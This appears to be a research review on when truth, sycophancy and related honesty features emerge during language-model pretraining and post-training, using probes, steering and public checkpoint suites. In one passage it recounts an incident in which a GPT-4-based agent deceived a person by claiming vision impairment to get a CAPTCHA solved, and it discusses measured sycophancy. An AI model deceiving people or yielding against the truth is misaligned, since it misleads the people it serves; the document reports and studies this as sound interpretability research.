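# When Honesty-Related Features Appear in Language Model Training: Evidence from Checkpoints and Base–Chat Comparisons

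## How researchers date a feature inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. Developers first train it for a long time on a very large body of text, then turn it into an assistant through shorter phases of training. As the model processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers. Some patterns in those numbers, called features, vary with properties related to honesty, such as whether the sentence is true or whether the coming reply will side with the user. To find out when a feature appeared, researchers look for it in copies of the model saved during training, or compare the model before and after it became an assistant.

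Knowing when a feature appeared narrows down its cause. If it was already present after a few billion tokens of web text, example dialogues that came later cannot have created it, although they may have strengthened it or changed what it does. This can help a developer who wants to alter the feature decide whether to start with the text or the dialogues.

### Truth, uncertainty, compliance and honesty

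A truth feature must track whether a statement is true, not only how likely its wording is. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found that after the words "The city of Paris is not in", Meta's LLaMA-2-70B model gives "France" the highest probability of any country, even though that makes the sentence false. Truth and log probability correlated at +0.85 across their plain city statements but at −0.63 across the negated ones. A feature that tracked only probable text would therefore look like a truth feature on the plain statements but would tend to be higher for false statements than for true ones in the negated set.

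An uncertainty feature varies with whether the model can answer a question correctly, or with how likely its answer is to be right. A compliance feature varies with whether the model is about to go along with a user, either by carrying out a request instead of refusing it or by agreeing at the expense of the truth (sycophancy). Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, measure two forms of sycophancy separately, deference and capitulation. Deference is a shift toward whatever verdict the user states, and capitulation is abandoning an earlier answer more often under pressure than after a neutral remark.

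Honesty concerns the relation between what a model represents and what it says, so none of these features amounts to honesty. A model that asserts a falsehood is mistaken if it represents the falsehood as true, and closer to lying if it represents it as false. Marks and Tegmark cite an incident that OpenAI documented in 2023, in which an agent built on GPT-4 got a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, by posing as vision-impaired. The agent wrote in its private notes that it should not reveal that it was a robot. Often the mismatch between what a model represents and what it says has a more ordinary explanation. A text predictor that continues a flat-earth forum post ought to produce flat-earth claims because those are the likely continuation, whatever its internal numbers encode about the Earth's shape.

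Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, splits the path from text to answer into two steps, encoding and readout, and measures each in six open base models and their post-trained versions. Simple classifiers could tell perfectly or almost perfectly from every model's internal numbers whether a negated statement was true, but several base models didn't use this information in their answers until after post-training. When the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text, post-training made their answers worse on average. Their sensitivity, measured as the distance between the two classes in standard deviations, fell by 0.34. An investigator who finds a truth feature can therefore check a model's answers against it, but can't assume that the answers are accurate.

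### The training sequence

OLMo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good worked example because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document every stage of its training in *Olmo 3*. Pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage, uses up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs and similar sources. At each step, an optimizer adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that define it, to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Mid-training follows, with 100 billion tokens of selected material on mathematics, code and general knowledge. The model is then trained on another 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on its size, to accustom it to long documents, and the result is the base model.

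Recent base models are trained on more than raw web text. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, included instruction data and written-out reasoning in the mid-training mix to prepare the model for later training. A feature present in a base model was therefore not necessarily learned from ordinary text.

Post-training turns the base model into a chat model, usually in three stages, for which Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, give the standard definitions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training on pairs of instructions and good answers, raising the probability of each answer given its instruction. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and minimises

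loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ), with r(y) = β · log( π(y) / π₀(y) ).

Here π(y) is the probability of answer y under the model in training, and π₀(y) is its probability under a fixed reference model, usually the model at the start of the stage. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how much weight departures from the reference receive. The loss falls when the chosen answer gains probability relative to the reference and the rejected one loses it. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model generates its own answers and a program checks them, for example against the solution of a mathematics problem or by running code. Training then reinforces the answers that pass.

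Developers vary this order, so a finding about the DPO stage of one model family may not apply to another. Ettinger and colleagues used SFT, DPO and RLVR to turn one base model into a "Think" model, which reasons at length, and an "Instruct" model, which answers directly. They also made a set of "RL-Zero" models by applying reinforcement learning directly to the same base. The 2026 release of Apertus, a Swiss model family, puts RLVR before DPO.

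### Checkpoints and the suites that publish them

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. Developers save checkpoints so they can recover from crashes, but most publish only the last one. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *LLM360*, argued for publishing all of them, since outsiders otherwise have to study the finished model or pay for their own training run. The training loss, which developers sometimes publish, is a poor substitute for checkpoints. Li and colleagues found that the loss declined almost steadily in OLMo 2 and Pythia while the activations first collapsed onto a few dimensions, then spread over many, then consolidated again.

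The research group EleutherAI set the pattern for open suites with Pythia. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes eight sizes of model trained on the same text in the same order, and a second set of eight trained on a version with near-duplicates removed. Within each set, differences between sizes therefore cannot come from the data. Liu and colleagues followed with Amber, and the Allen Institute with OLMo 2, described in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), and then OLMo 3. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) added a multilingual family from ETH Zürich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre, which *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) extended to images and sound. The last model on the list has 3 billion parameters and is described in Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025), and its saved stages are in *SmolLM3 3B checkpoints*, also from Hugging Face.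 In the table, sizes are in parameters, the number of weights in a model, and M, B and T stand for million, billion and trillion.

| Suite | Sizes | Training tokens before post-training | Public checkpoints before post-training | Public post-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M to 12B | 300B | 154 per model | none |
| Amber | 7B | 1.26T | 360 | AmberChat (SFT), AmberSafe (SFT, then DPO) |
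| OLMo 2 | 1B to 32B | about 4T for 1B and 7B | thousands across the family | SFT, DPO, RLVR |
| OLMo 3 | 7B, 32B | up to 5.9T, plus 100B in mid-training and 50B (7B) or 100B (32B) for long documents | all intermediate checkpoints | SFT, DPO, RLVR; RL-Zero at 7B |
| Apertus 1.0 | 8B, 70B | 15T | intermediate checkpoints | one Instruct model per size (SFT, then preference training) |
| Apertus 1.5 | 8B, 70B | a further 4T (8B) or 2T (70B) | major intermediate checkpoints | SFT, RLVR, DPO; a last alignment stage at 8B |
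| SmolLM3 | 3B | 11.2T, plus 100B for long documents | 118, plus 10 for long documents | reasoning stage, SFT, a DPO variant, merged final model |

New model families keep becoming available. Huang and Cai, for example, studied 741 checkpoints from ten families, including 53 from the pretraining and mid-training of the 3.7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon.

The spacing of checkpoints matters as much as their number. Pythia has checkpoints at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then one every 1,000 steps, or 2.1 billion tokens. Amber has one about every 3.5 billion tokens. SmolLM3's are 94.4 billion tokens apart, so anything the model learned in its first 90 billion tokens is already present at the first checkpoint after the start.

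### Reading a feature and pushing on it

An activation is the vector of numbers that a model computes at a given layer and token. Amber computes a vector of 4,096 numbers for every token at each of its 32 layers, so researchers must first choose which activations to study. Marks and Tegmark chose by experiment. They gave a model the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, replaced one activation at a time with its counterpart from the same sentence about Toronto, and recorded how far each replacement moved the answer from "false" toward "true". The activations that mattered were those over the city's name, those over the statement's last word and closing punctuation, and those just before the answer. Marks and Tegmark then looked for a representation of truth in the activations over the last word and punctuation.

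A direction is a vector in this space along which some concept varies. A linear probe is a simple classifier used to find such a direction. It multiplies each entry of an activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a cut-off. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) compares several ways to fit probes, including logistic regression, which chooses weights to make the correct labels as probable as possible, and support vector machines, which separate the classes by the widest possible gap. It also includes a small neural network, which is nonlinear and can detect patterns that no single direction captures.

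The simplest method needs no fitting at all. The difference of means is the average activation of one class minus the average of the other. Take a toy model whose activations have two entries. Two true statements give (5, 1) and (3, 3), with average (4, 2). Two false ones give (0, 2) and (2, 4), with average (1, 3). The direction is then (4, 2) − (1, 3) = (3, −1). Now a new statement arrives with activation (3, 2). Its score along the direction is 3 × 3 + 2 × (−1) = 7. The same sum comes to 10 for the average true statement and 0 for the average false one, and with a cut-off halfway between, at 5, the new statement counts as true. (The projection proper is 7 divided by the direction's length, √10, or about 2.2. Dividing every score by the same number leaves their order unchanged.)

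Marks and Tegmark prefer the difference of means because logistic regression tilts its weights away from any overlap between the truth direction and the direction of another property, such as topic. This can help it classify, but the tilted vector is no longer the direction along which truth varies. In their tests, the difference of means classified about as well as the alternatives and had more effect on the model's output.

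Researchers usually score a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. If a probe gives three held-out true statements scores of 9, 7 and 4, and three false ones scores of 5, 1 and −2, the true statement scores higher in eight of the nine true-false pairs. The exception is 4 against 5, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores and needs no cut-off, which helps when activations grow or shrink over training.

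A high AUROC shows that the information is available to the researcher. Whether the model makes any use of it is a separate matter, and for that researchers turn to steering, which adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs. In the toy model, adding (3, −1) to the average false statement (1, 3) gives exactly (4, 2), the average true one. If the model then treats false statements as true, the direction has causal influence. Comparing the effect across checkpoints takes some care, because the typical size of activations changes during pretraining and a fixed push may be a nudge at one checkpoint and overwhelming at another. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, therefore scale it:

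new activation = old activation + c · μ · v / ‖v‖,

where v is the direction, ‖v‖ its length and μ the average length of activations at that layer in the model under test. The coefficient c then expresses the push as a fraction of a normal activation, whatever the checkpoint.

### Four meanings of "emerged"

When researchers using these tools say a feature "has emerged", they can mean at least four different things. They may mean that a probe can read the feature from the model's activations, or that the feature's direction is similar to its direction in the final model. Researchers usually measure this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They may also mean that steering along the direction changes the model's behaviour, or that the model shows the behaviour in ordinary answers, without any intervention on its activations.

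Different tests can give very different dates for the same feature. In an invented example, a team trains a model on 1,000 billion tokens, then applies SFT, and at each checkpoint tests how the model handles true and false statements. The team uses four tests, each with its own passing threshold: an AUROC of 0.80, a cosine of 0.80 between the checkpoint's direction and the direction at the end of pretraining, 20% of answers flipped by steering, and 75% of answers correct unaided.

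| Checkpoint | Probe AUROC | Cosine with final direction | Answers flipped by steering | Correct unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10B tokens | 0.61 | 0.12 | 2% | 50% |
| 30B tokens | **0.84** | 0.31 | 6% | 51% |
| 100B tokens | 0.91 | 0.48 | **27%** | 53% |
| 600B tokens | 0.95 | **0.83** | 41% | 58% |
| 1,000B tokens (base model) | 0.96 | 1.00 | 44% | 61% |
| after SFT | 0.96 | 0.93 | 45% | **88%** |

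The onset, the first checkpoint to pass, is 30 billion tokens by the probe, 100 billion by steering, 600 billion by resemblance, and only after pretraining by behaviour. All four dates are correct, so one team could report that the model "learns truth" in the first 3% of pretraining and another that SFT teaches it, using the same checkpoints. The dates also depend on the threshold. If the required AUROC is 0.90, the probe's onset moves from 30 billion to 100 billion tokens. Resemblance is measured by cosine similarity, which must reach 1 at the reference checkpoint because the direction is compared with itself there. It therefore shows when a direction settles, but is little guide to when a useful one first existed.

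In real models, a direction can work for steering before it reaches its final form. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted directions for character traits, including sycophancy, from OLMo 3 checkpoints and could steer with them after 0.22% of pretraining, or around 13 billion tokens. At that point the directions had a cosine of only about 0.3 with their final versions. That similarity is weak but unlikely to be chance. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, although the fair baseline is somewhat higher because real activations are not spread evenly. The model's reliability in expressing a trait when prompted followed a different course, and checkpoints that seldom expressed the trait could still yield directions that steered strongly.

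Each test also has its own source of error. A probe may pick up on wording that happens to correlate with truth. Steering shows that a direction can change the output, but not that the model relies on that direction without intervention. A model can fail a behavioural test because it lacks a skill unrelated to the feature, such as understanding the question, so Huang and Cai screen every checkpoint with questions whose answers are known and flag the checkpoints that fail.

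### Two models or a whole run

The easiest way to date a feature is to compare a base model with the chat model made from it. Many developers publish both, including some who release no checkpoints in between. Researchers can run the same probe on each model, or train a crosscoder, a dictionary of features learned from both models at once. Either way, the comparison covers only two points in training. A feature found in the base model arose before the end of pretraining or mid-training, a stretch of 15 trillion tokens in Apertus 1.0. A feature found only in the chat model arose in post-training, but without checkpoints from the separate stages, researchers can't tell whether SFT, DPO or RLVR was responsible. The chat model is also not always built from the last base checkpoint. Liu and colleagues built AmberSafe from checkpoint 355 of Amber, so comparing it with Amber's last checkpoint mixes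 the effects of post-training with those of the final stretch of pretraining.

A checkpoint sweep runs the same test on checkpoints from the whole training run and can place a feature's onset between the last checkpoint to fail and the first to pass. In OLMo 3 7B, for example, Huang and Cai found that yielding to users rose sharply as mid-training began. A base–chat comparison would have shown only that the base model already yielded, which could have led researchers to conclude wrongly that ordinary web text was enough to cause it.

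In a sweep, researchers must also decide whether to fit a new probe at every checkpoint or apply one probe to all of them. Using one probe tends to give a later date, because it detects the information only once the model represents it in the form the probe was fitted to, whereas a new probe can detect whatever form the information takes at that checkpoint. Fixing the layer in advance may also make a feature seem to appear late if the feature moves between layers during training.

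If a feature is already present at the first checkpoint, a sweep can show only that it appeared by then. In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) could place the first signs of grammatical word endings in Pythia at or before about 100 million tokens, but not in OLMo 3, which has no public checkpoints from so early. Comparing dates across model suites also requires a common scale. Ten billion tokens is 3% of Pythia's training but less than 0.2% of OLMo 3's, so a feature can appear at the same token count in both models but at different percentages of training. A phrase such as "very early in pretraining" therefore means little without the total number of training tokens.

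Knowing when a feature appeared is not enough to identify its cause. If it appears when the training data change, the new data are the most obvious explanation, but the learning rate may have changed at the same time, and most suites contain only one run of each model. A firmer test is to resume training from an earlier checkpoint with different data. Biderman and colleagues did this to study gender bias in Pythia. They repeated the last 7% and the last 21% of training with most masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones, and the models scored lower on a benchmark of bias.

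## Amber: truth readings from 360 checkpoints, and what word choice can fake

The first checkpoint sweep for a truth feature used Amber, a 7-billion-parameter model. In *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fitted probes to all 360 of its checkpoints and concluded that its activations separate true statements from false ones early in pretraining. This result shows when a truth feature appeared only if the probes detected truth itself rather than wording that correlates with it.

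### The first sweep

For truth, Qian and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions about common misconceptions. They joined each question to one of its multiple-choice answers and labelled the result true or false. Four other datasets covered toxic statements about minority groups, breaches of privacy, stereotypes, and sentences with the case of some letters randomly changed. Each dataset had about equal numbers of each label, so guessing would score about 50%.

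The procedure was the same for all five datasets. The researchers ran each statement through the model and recorded the activation at the statement's last token in each of the 32 layers. They trained a separate linear probe for each layer of each checkpoint on a random four-fifths of the statements and tested it on the remaining fifth. That made 360 × 32 = 11,520 probes per dataset.

Probe accuracy rose at the start of pretraining and then fluctuated for the rest of the run. It was highest in the middle layers, around layer 18. The first 60 checkpoints of OLMo 7B, a predecessor of OLMo 2, showed the same pattern. The rise can't be dated more precisely than "early" because Qian and colleagues set no threshold for a probe to pass and name no onset.

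They also claimed that training has two phases, fitting and compression. At each layer they estimated how strongly the activations depend on the labels and on the first layer's activations, which stand in for the input text. Both dependences rise during fitting. During the much longer compression phase, dependence on the input falls while dependence on the labels keeps rising. Qian and colleagues interpret this as the model discarding irrelevant detail.

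The published checkpoints showed only compression. The researchers saw fitting when they retrained the start of Amber from random weights and saved checkpoints more often. This suggests that fitting would end within about the first 3.5 billion tokens, or 0.3% of the run. However, their estimator is based on distances between activations, so it can also change when activations merely grow or shrink.

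### Steering with a vector from halfway through pretraining

To test whether the directions could change behaviour, Qian and colleagues computed a difference of means at checkpoint 179, halfway through pretraining. They added this difference to the activations of AmberChat, the chat model made from Amber, at every step as it wrote its answers. Two fine-tuned GPT-3 models judged the answers, one for truthfulness and one for informativeness. Informativeness matters because a model can avoid every falsehood by declining to answer. The combined score is the product of the two rates. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

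| Model | Truthful | Informative | Combined | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmberChat | 0.393 | 0.948 | 0.373 | 0.366 |
| with the vector from checkpoint 179 | 0.732 | 0.934 | 0.684 | 0.336 |
| with a vector from AmberChat itself | 0.698 | 0.948 | 0.662 | 0.339 |
| fine-tuned on true answers instead | 0.423 | 0.960 | 0.406 | 0.236 |

The vector from the half-trained model worked about as well in AmberChat, the finished assistant, as one taken from AmberChat itself. Steering lowered AmberChat's MMLU score by three points, about a quarter of its lead over the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Its accuracy at recognising stereotypes also fell, from 0.538 to 0.500, which is what guessing would score.

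It is less clear what the vector changed in the answers. Qian and colleagues built it from TruthfulQA statements and tested it on other TruthfulQA questions, so any style that the benchmark's true answers share would carry over. They limited steering strength by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and judged values below 6 acceptable. One answer within that limit was that a person struck by a penny dropped from the Empire State Building "would not be able to answer this question". This avoids the myth that the penny does serious harm, but leaves out what would actually happen.

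### How wording can pass for truth

Even a model with random weights gives each word its own vector and mixes the vectors of earlier words into later positions. A probe can therefore often detect which words a statement contains. If the true statements in a dataset contain "not" more often than the false ones, a probe can beat chance just by detecting "not". Splitting the dataset randomly into training and test sets doesn't reveal this problem, because the test statements have the same imbalance.

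*Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) showed that TruthfulQA has an imbalance of this kind, using a version that pairs one true answer with one false answer. According to its project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation such as "No", compared with 6% of the false ones. Someone who labeled answers true if they opened with a negation and false otherwise would be right 59.5% of the time without seeing the questions.

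Namjoo and colleagues trained a logistic regression on six features of each answer: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it has, how much it hedges, how long it is, how long its words are and how varied they are. The classifier reached 68.9% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.715. Without the count of negations, accuracy fell to 62.5%. Denial is often the right response to a question about a misconception, so negation isn't wholly a flaw in the benchmark. But a classifier can learn to favour denials without distinguishing misconceptions from true claims.

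Qian and colleagues used the original multiple-choice answers, but TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on that format with the question hidden. The benchmark's creators responded with the two-answer version, which is the source of the 68.9% figure. According to *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, they kept its answers similar in format and length where possible. Neither figure is the exact score that wording alone would give on Amber's test. For example, the original format can be gamed by comparing the options with one another, which a probe that reads one statement at a time can't do.

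The random split may also have raised the probes' accuracy. TruthfulQA has several answers to each question, and some are paraphrases of each other. If Qian and colleagues split individual statements rather than whole questions, a probe could have been trained on a near-copy of a test statement.

Qian and colleagues also describe the same early rise and middle-layer advantage for the dataset with altered letters, whose labels depend on neither truth nor meaning. The shape of the truth curve therefore can't show that the probes were detecting truth.

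### Untrained models and wording-only floors

The simplest control is to run the same probe on a model that has learned nothing. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* did this by replacing the weights of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with random ones, then testing four kinds of probe on true and false statements about animals. The AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58 with random weights, and all four were 1.0 with the trained weights. For these statements, at least, the probes depended on something the model had learned.

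The probe could still be detecting vocabulary, because training can make words easier for a probe to read. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes on OLMo 2 1B to tell sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" from neutral counterparts such as "She greeted the woman". Averaged over layers, accuracy was 0.59 in the untrained model and 0.94 after 4,000 training steps. A classifier that used only which words each sentence contained, without a language model, scored 0.86. A probe that mostly detects charged words could therefore score near chance before training and then improve steeply.

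Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading every probe score against two reference points. The floor is what simple classifiers achieve from a restricted description of the input, which for text is its words and letter sequences. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The distance between them is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

share = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

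An accuracy of 0.80 is 60% of the way from a floor of 0.50 to a ceiling of 1, but only a third of the way from a floor of 0.70.

Garg computed floors for the datasets that Marks and Tegmark had used to find truth directions, and most were near chance. Wording alone gave 0.46 on statements about which country a city is in, 0.45 on their negations and 0.53 on statements about companies. The floors were somewhat higher for Spanish–English translations (0.65) and common claims (0.62).

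The exceptions were comparisons between numbers, which scored 0.99 for "larger than" and 0.97 for "smaller than". A classifier can learn without any arithmetic that a statement is usually true if it starts with a high number followed by "is larger than". High accuracy on the city statements is therefore much better evidence of a truth feature than the same accuracy on TruthfulQA or the number comparisons. Garg's floors are lower bounds, because a stronger text classifier could raise them.

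### Transfer to new data

A stricter test is to train a probe on one dataset and apply it to another, where the first dataset's wording cues should be useless or misleading. Garg compared the accuracies Marks and Tegmark published for two LLaMA-2 models with those of wording-only classifiers trained and tested on the same datasets.

| Trained on | Tested on | Wording only | Probe, 13B model | Probe, 70B model |
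|---|---|---|---|---|
| "larger than" and "smaller than" | translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| cities and negated cities | negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| cities | negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "larger than" | "smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the first two rows, wording doesn't help predict whether a statement is true, yet the probes are almost always right. This is strong evidence that they detect something close to truth. The training data in both rows include statements of opposite form. The last two rows show what can happen when the training data lack that variety. A classifier that has learned to call "larger than" statements true when they begin with a high number gets every "smaller than" statement wrong. The 13B model's probe was right only 7% of the time, so it had probably learned something similar.

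Qian and colleagues trained and tested their truth probes within TruthfulQA, so they did not run such a test. Probes on a model of Amber's size might well fail it. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, probes trained on plain statements failed on the negated versions for all six topics in Llama-2-7B. They did better than chance on four topics in Llama-3.1-8B and on all six in the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 chat model.

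The choice of layer matters for the same reason. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compares a direction that works for both plain and negated statements with one that reverses between them. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general one for about 10%, but by the middle layers the general direction accounted for more. This fits the higher accuracy that Qian and colleagues found in Amber's middle layers, but we can't tell from accuracy alone which kind of direction their probes found.

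Word choice can also distort the readings of probes for lying. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), changing the instruction wordings used to fit a probe reversed its readings of who had lied.

### Rewritten test items

Changing the wording of answers while keeping their labels can also expose a shortcut. Namjoo and colleagues collected 131 questions about misconceptions in which the false answer has features typical of true ones, such as an opening negation, and the true answer is a bare assertion. A classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B and trained on TruthfulQA was right on only 26.7% of this test, far below chance, because it had learned to associate those features with true answers. After training on a subset of TruthfulQA with most of the stylistic imbalance removed, the same kind of classifier scored 45.0%.

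A probe can depend partly on wording and still detect more than wording. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tests probes that predict which capabilities a query calls for. On 220 queries with misleading wording, probe accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 94.0% to 60.5%, while the accuracy of a classifier based only on which words were present fell from 83.3% to 38.6%.

An exploratory study of OLMo 3 7B, published as a forum post, shows how much wording can alter a training curve. The researchers took 39 checkpoints, from the untrained model to the final Instruct model, and computed directions from harmless requests to seven categories of harmful ones. AUROC was already around 0.9 when the model was still close to random initialization, before it could have learned anything about harm. The harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets, so their wording differed in many ways that the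 directions could detect.

When a language model rewrote the test requests in different vocabulary, AUROC at early checkpoints fell to about 0.6–0.8 in some categories. Scores for violence and privacy stayed near the maximum even in the untrained model, so rewriting had not removed every cue. The untrained model scored close to chance only when the harmless requests kept the sentence structure of the harmful ones. The steering results differed from the original AUROC curve, since only directions from about step 100,000 onward predictably changed the Instruct model's refusals.

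The same researchers also tracked a truth direction on the city statements. Its AUROC started much lower and rose gradually during pretraining, as one would expect from a dataset whose wording offers few clues about which statements are true. They didn't test the direction on other data, so this is only weak evidence for a truth feature that develops with training.

### Matched pairs and misleading dates

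Researchers can also design the data so that wording reveals little about the label. In a matched pair, two sentences are identical except for the part that decides the label. Reblitz-Richardson wrote 200 such pairs. In one, a woman lies to her parents either "to protect her younger brother" or "to humiliate" him. The contrasting words are mild by themselves, but they still differ, and a word-only classifier reached 0.63.

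Reblitz-Richardson therefore trained the probe on three types of pair and tested it on a fourth that shared almost none of the contrasting words. In the final OLMo 2 1B model, the probe scored 0.848, against 0.598 for the word-only classifier. In the early checkpoints, its accuracy on this test rose from 0.55 before training to about 0.82 by step 9,000, or roughly 19 billion tokens. The feature concerns morality, not truth, but the result shows that a feature can still appear early under a strict control for word choice. Other researchers have built a matched-pair dataset with a million truth labels.

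Reblitz-Richardson's ordinary probes, trained and tested on the same type of sentence, show how wording can distort estimates of when a feature appears. Onset is defined as the point where mean accuracy across layers reaches 0.70.

| Sentences differ in | Wording-only floor | Onset (step) | Accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a morally charged word | 0.86 | 1,000 | 0.96 |
| a positive or negative adjective | 0.80 | 2,000 | 0.98 |
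| a mild word that changes the moral meaning | 0.63 | 5,000 | 0.77 |
| grammatical correctness | 0.59 | 6,000 | 0.77 |

Onset came earlier in datasets where wording alone better predicted the label. Four datasets are too few to establish a rule, but they are enough to cast doubt on comparisons of onset dates when the floors differ. For example, onset was earlier for morality than for grammar, but that alone doesn't show that the model learned morality first.

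### Measuring change after accuracy levels off

Accuracy has another weakness in a long sweep. Once a probe is nearly always right, the score can't rise much further even if the two classes keep moving apart. Reblitz-Richardson proposed measuring fragility instead, by adding random noise to the activations until the probe fails. The critical noise is

σ* = the smallest σ for which accuracy on h + ε falls below 0.6,

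where h is the activation and ε is random noise with standard deviation σ in every entry. A low σ* means that the representation is fragile.

For morally charged words, mean accuracy rose only from 0.94 to 0.95 between steps 4,000 and 36,000. Critical noise fell from 18.3 to 4.7 over the same period, mostly because the size of the activations changed, which alters the effect of a fixed amount of noise just as it alters the effect of a fixed steering push. After Reblitz-Richardson scaled each layer's activations to a standard size, critical noise changed little, from 13.8 to 15.0.

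The metric was more useful for comparing training data. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned copies of an early OLMo 2 checkpoint on moral tales, on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or on text by Darwin. Probe accuracy ended at 0.74 or 0.75 in all three. With activation size controlled, critical noise was 1.37 for the repeated statements and 1.75 and 1.87 for the other two, so the repeated statements produced the most fragile representation. The effect is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the tales and the repeated statements ran from 0.01 to 0.91.

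So Amber's truth representation could have kept changing after accuracy plateaued. But the apparent changes measured by fragility in OLMo 2 mostly disappeared after correction, so there is little reason to assume that large changes occurred during Amber's plateau.

### What survives of the Amber result

The steering result is the more robust part of the study. By the middle of pretraining, Amber had a direction that could make AmberChat's answers to TruthfulQA more truthful, even after supervised fine-tuning. Qian and colleagues found a similar effect in OLMo 7B, where a vector from checkpoint 279 raised the fine-tuned model's combined score from 0.458 to 0.646. The direction may represent truth, a tendency to deny popular claims, or a mixture. Steering a model on questions where the popular belief is correct would help distinguish these, because a tendency to deny popular claims would make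 those answers worse.

The early date is much less certain. The probes became better at predicting TruthfulQA's labels early in pretraining, but Qian and colleagues didn't report how well wording alone predicts those labels or how well probes do on the untrained model, so it is unclear how much of the improvement concerned truth. Amber's checkpoints are public, and better test data now exist. Namjoo and colleagues have released a subset of 476 TruthfulQA pairs on which their six features score an AUROC of only 0.528, and wording alone predicts the labels of the city statements at close to chance. Training probes on one of these datasets and testing them on the other could show when Amber began to represent truth. The existing evidence shows that the model had a steerable direction by about 630 billion tokens, but not when that direction first appeared.

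## Pythia: facts are memorised first, and a truth signal follows

Nobody labels pretraining text as true or false, so it isn't obvious why a model like Amber should acquire a truth direction. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, by Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), offers an explanation that also predicts when the direction should appear. They propose that a model first memorises facts. It can then compare new text with what it has memorised, which helps it predict what comes next. They worked out the details in a very small transformer, then looked for the same order of events in checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B.

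### The truth co-occurrence hypothesis

The explanation assumes that, in text, true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near false ones. Ravfogel and colleagues call this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can raise the probability of "flat", which lowers its loss.

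They checked the assumption on MAVEN-FACT, a collection of 2,913 news articles in which annotators labelled every mention of an event by how certain it is that the event happened. Of the 71,274 mentions with a definite label, 2.09% were certainly false. If these were scattered at random, two mentions from the same article would both be false with probability 0.0209², or about 0.00044. The observed rate was 0.0009, about twice as high. The share of false mentions also varied 23% more from article to article than it would by chance.

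This is weaker support than it seems, because the labelling scheme counts an event as certainly false if the text presents it as not having happened. A correct report that a planned strike did not take place therefore contains a "false" event but no false statement. The figures show that denials cluster within news articles. Finding out whether false claims cluster on the web would require checking the claims themselves.

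### The persona account

The hypothesis grew out of an earlier proposal by Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. They start from the fact that web text comes from many sources, some more reliable than others. If reliable sources share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts, a model can group them into a truthful "persona". It can then infer from the text so far which persona is writing and continue accordingly. (These personas are types of author, whereas the persona vectors discussed later are directions for character traits.)

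The first evidence comes from Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model. A linear probe on Alpaca's activations over a TruthfulQA question could predict whether its answer would be truthful before it had written any of that answer. The probe's F1 score, which balances false alarms against missed cases, peaked at about 65%, modestly better than guessing.

Joshi and colleagues then fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions. On the remaining questions, the share of truthful answers rose from 39.0% to 74.4%, as judged by a fine-tuned GPT-3 model. Training on false answers lowered it to 9.8%, and training on ordinary question-answering data did not raise it. The questions are factually unrelated, so Alpaca could not have learned the test answers from the training answers.

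But Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that it could have picked up the benchmark's leaning toward denials. On 83 questions about misconceptions from another benchmark, truthful fine-tuning raised the score only from 54.2% to 59.4%, with a margin of error of more than 10 points on each figure. Untruthful fine-tuning had a much clearer effect, lowering the score to 30.7%.

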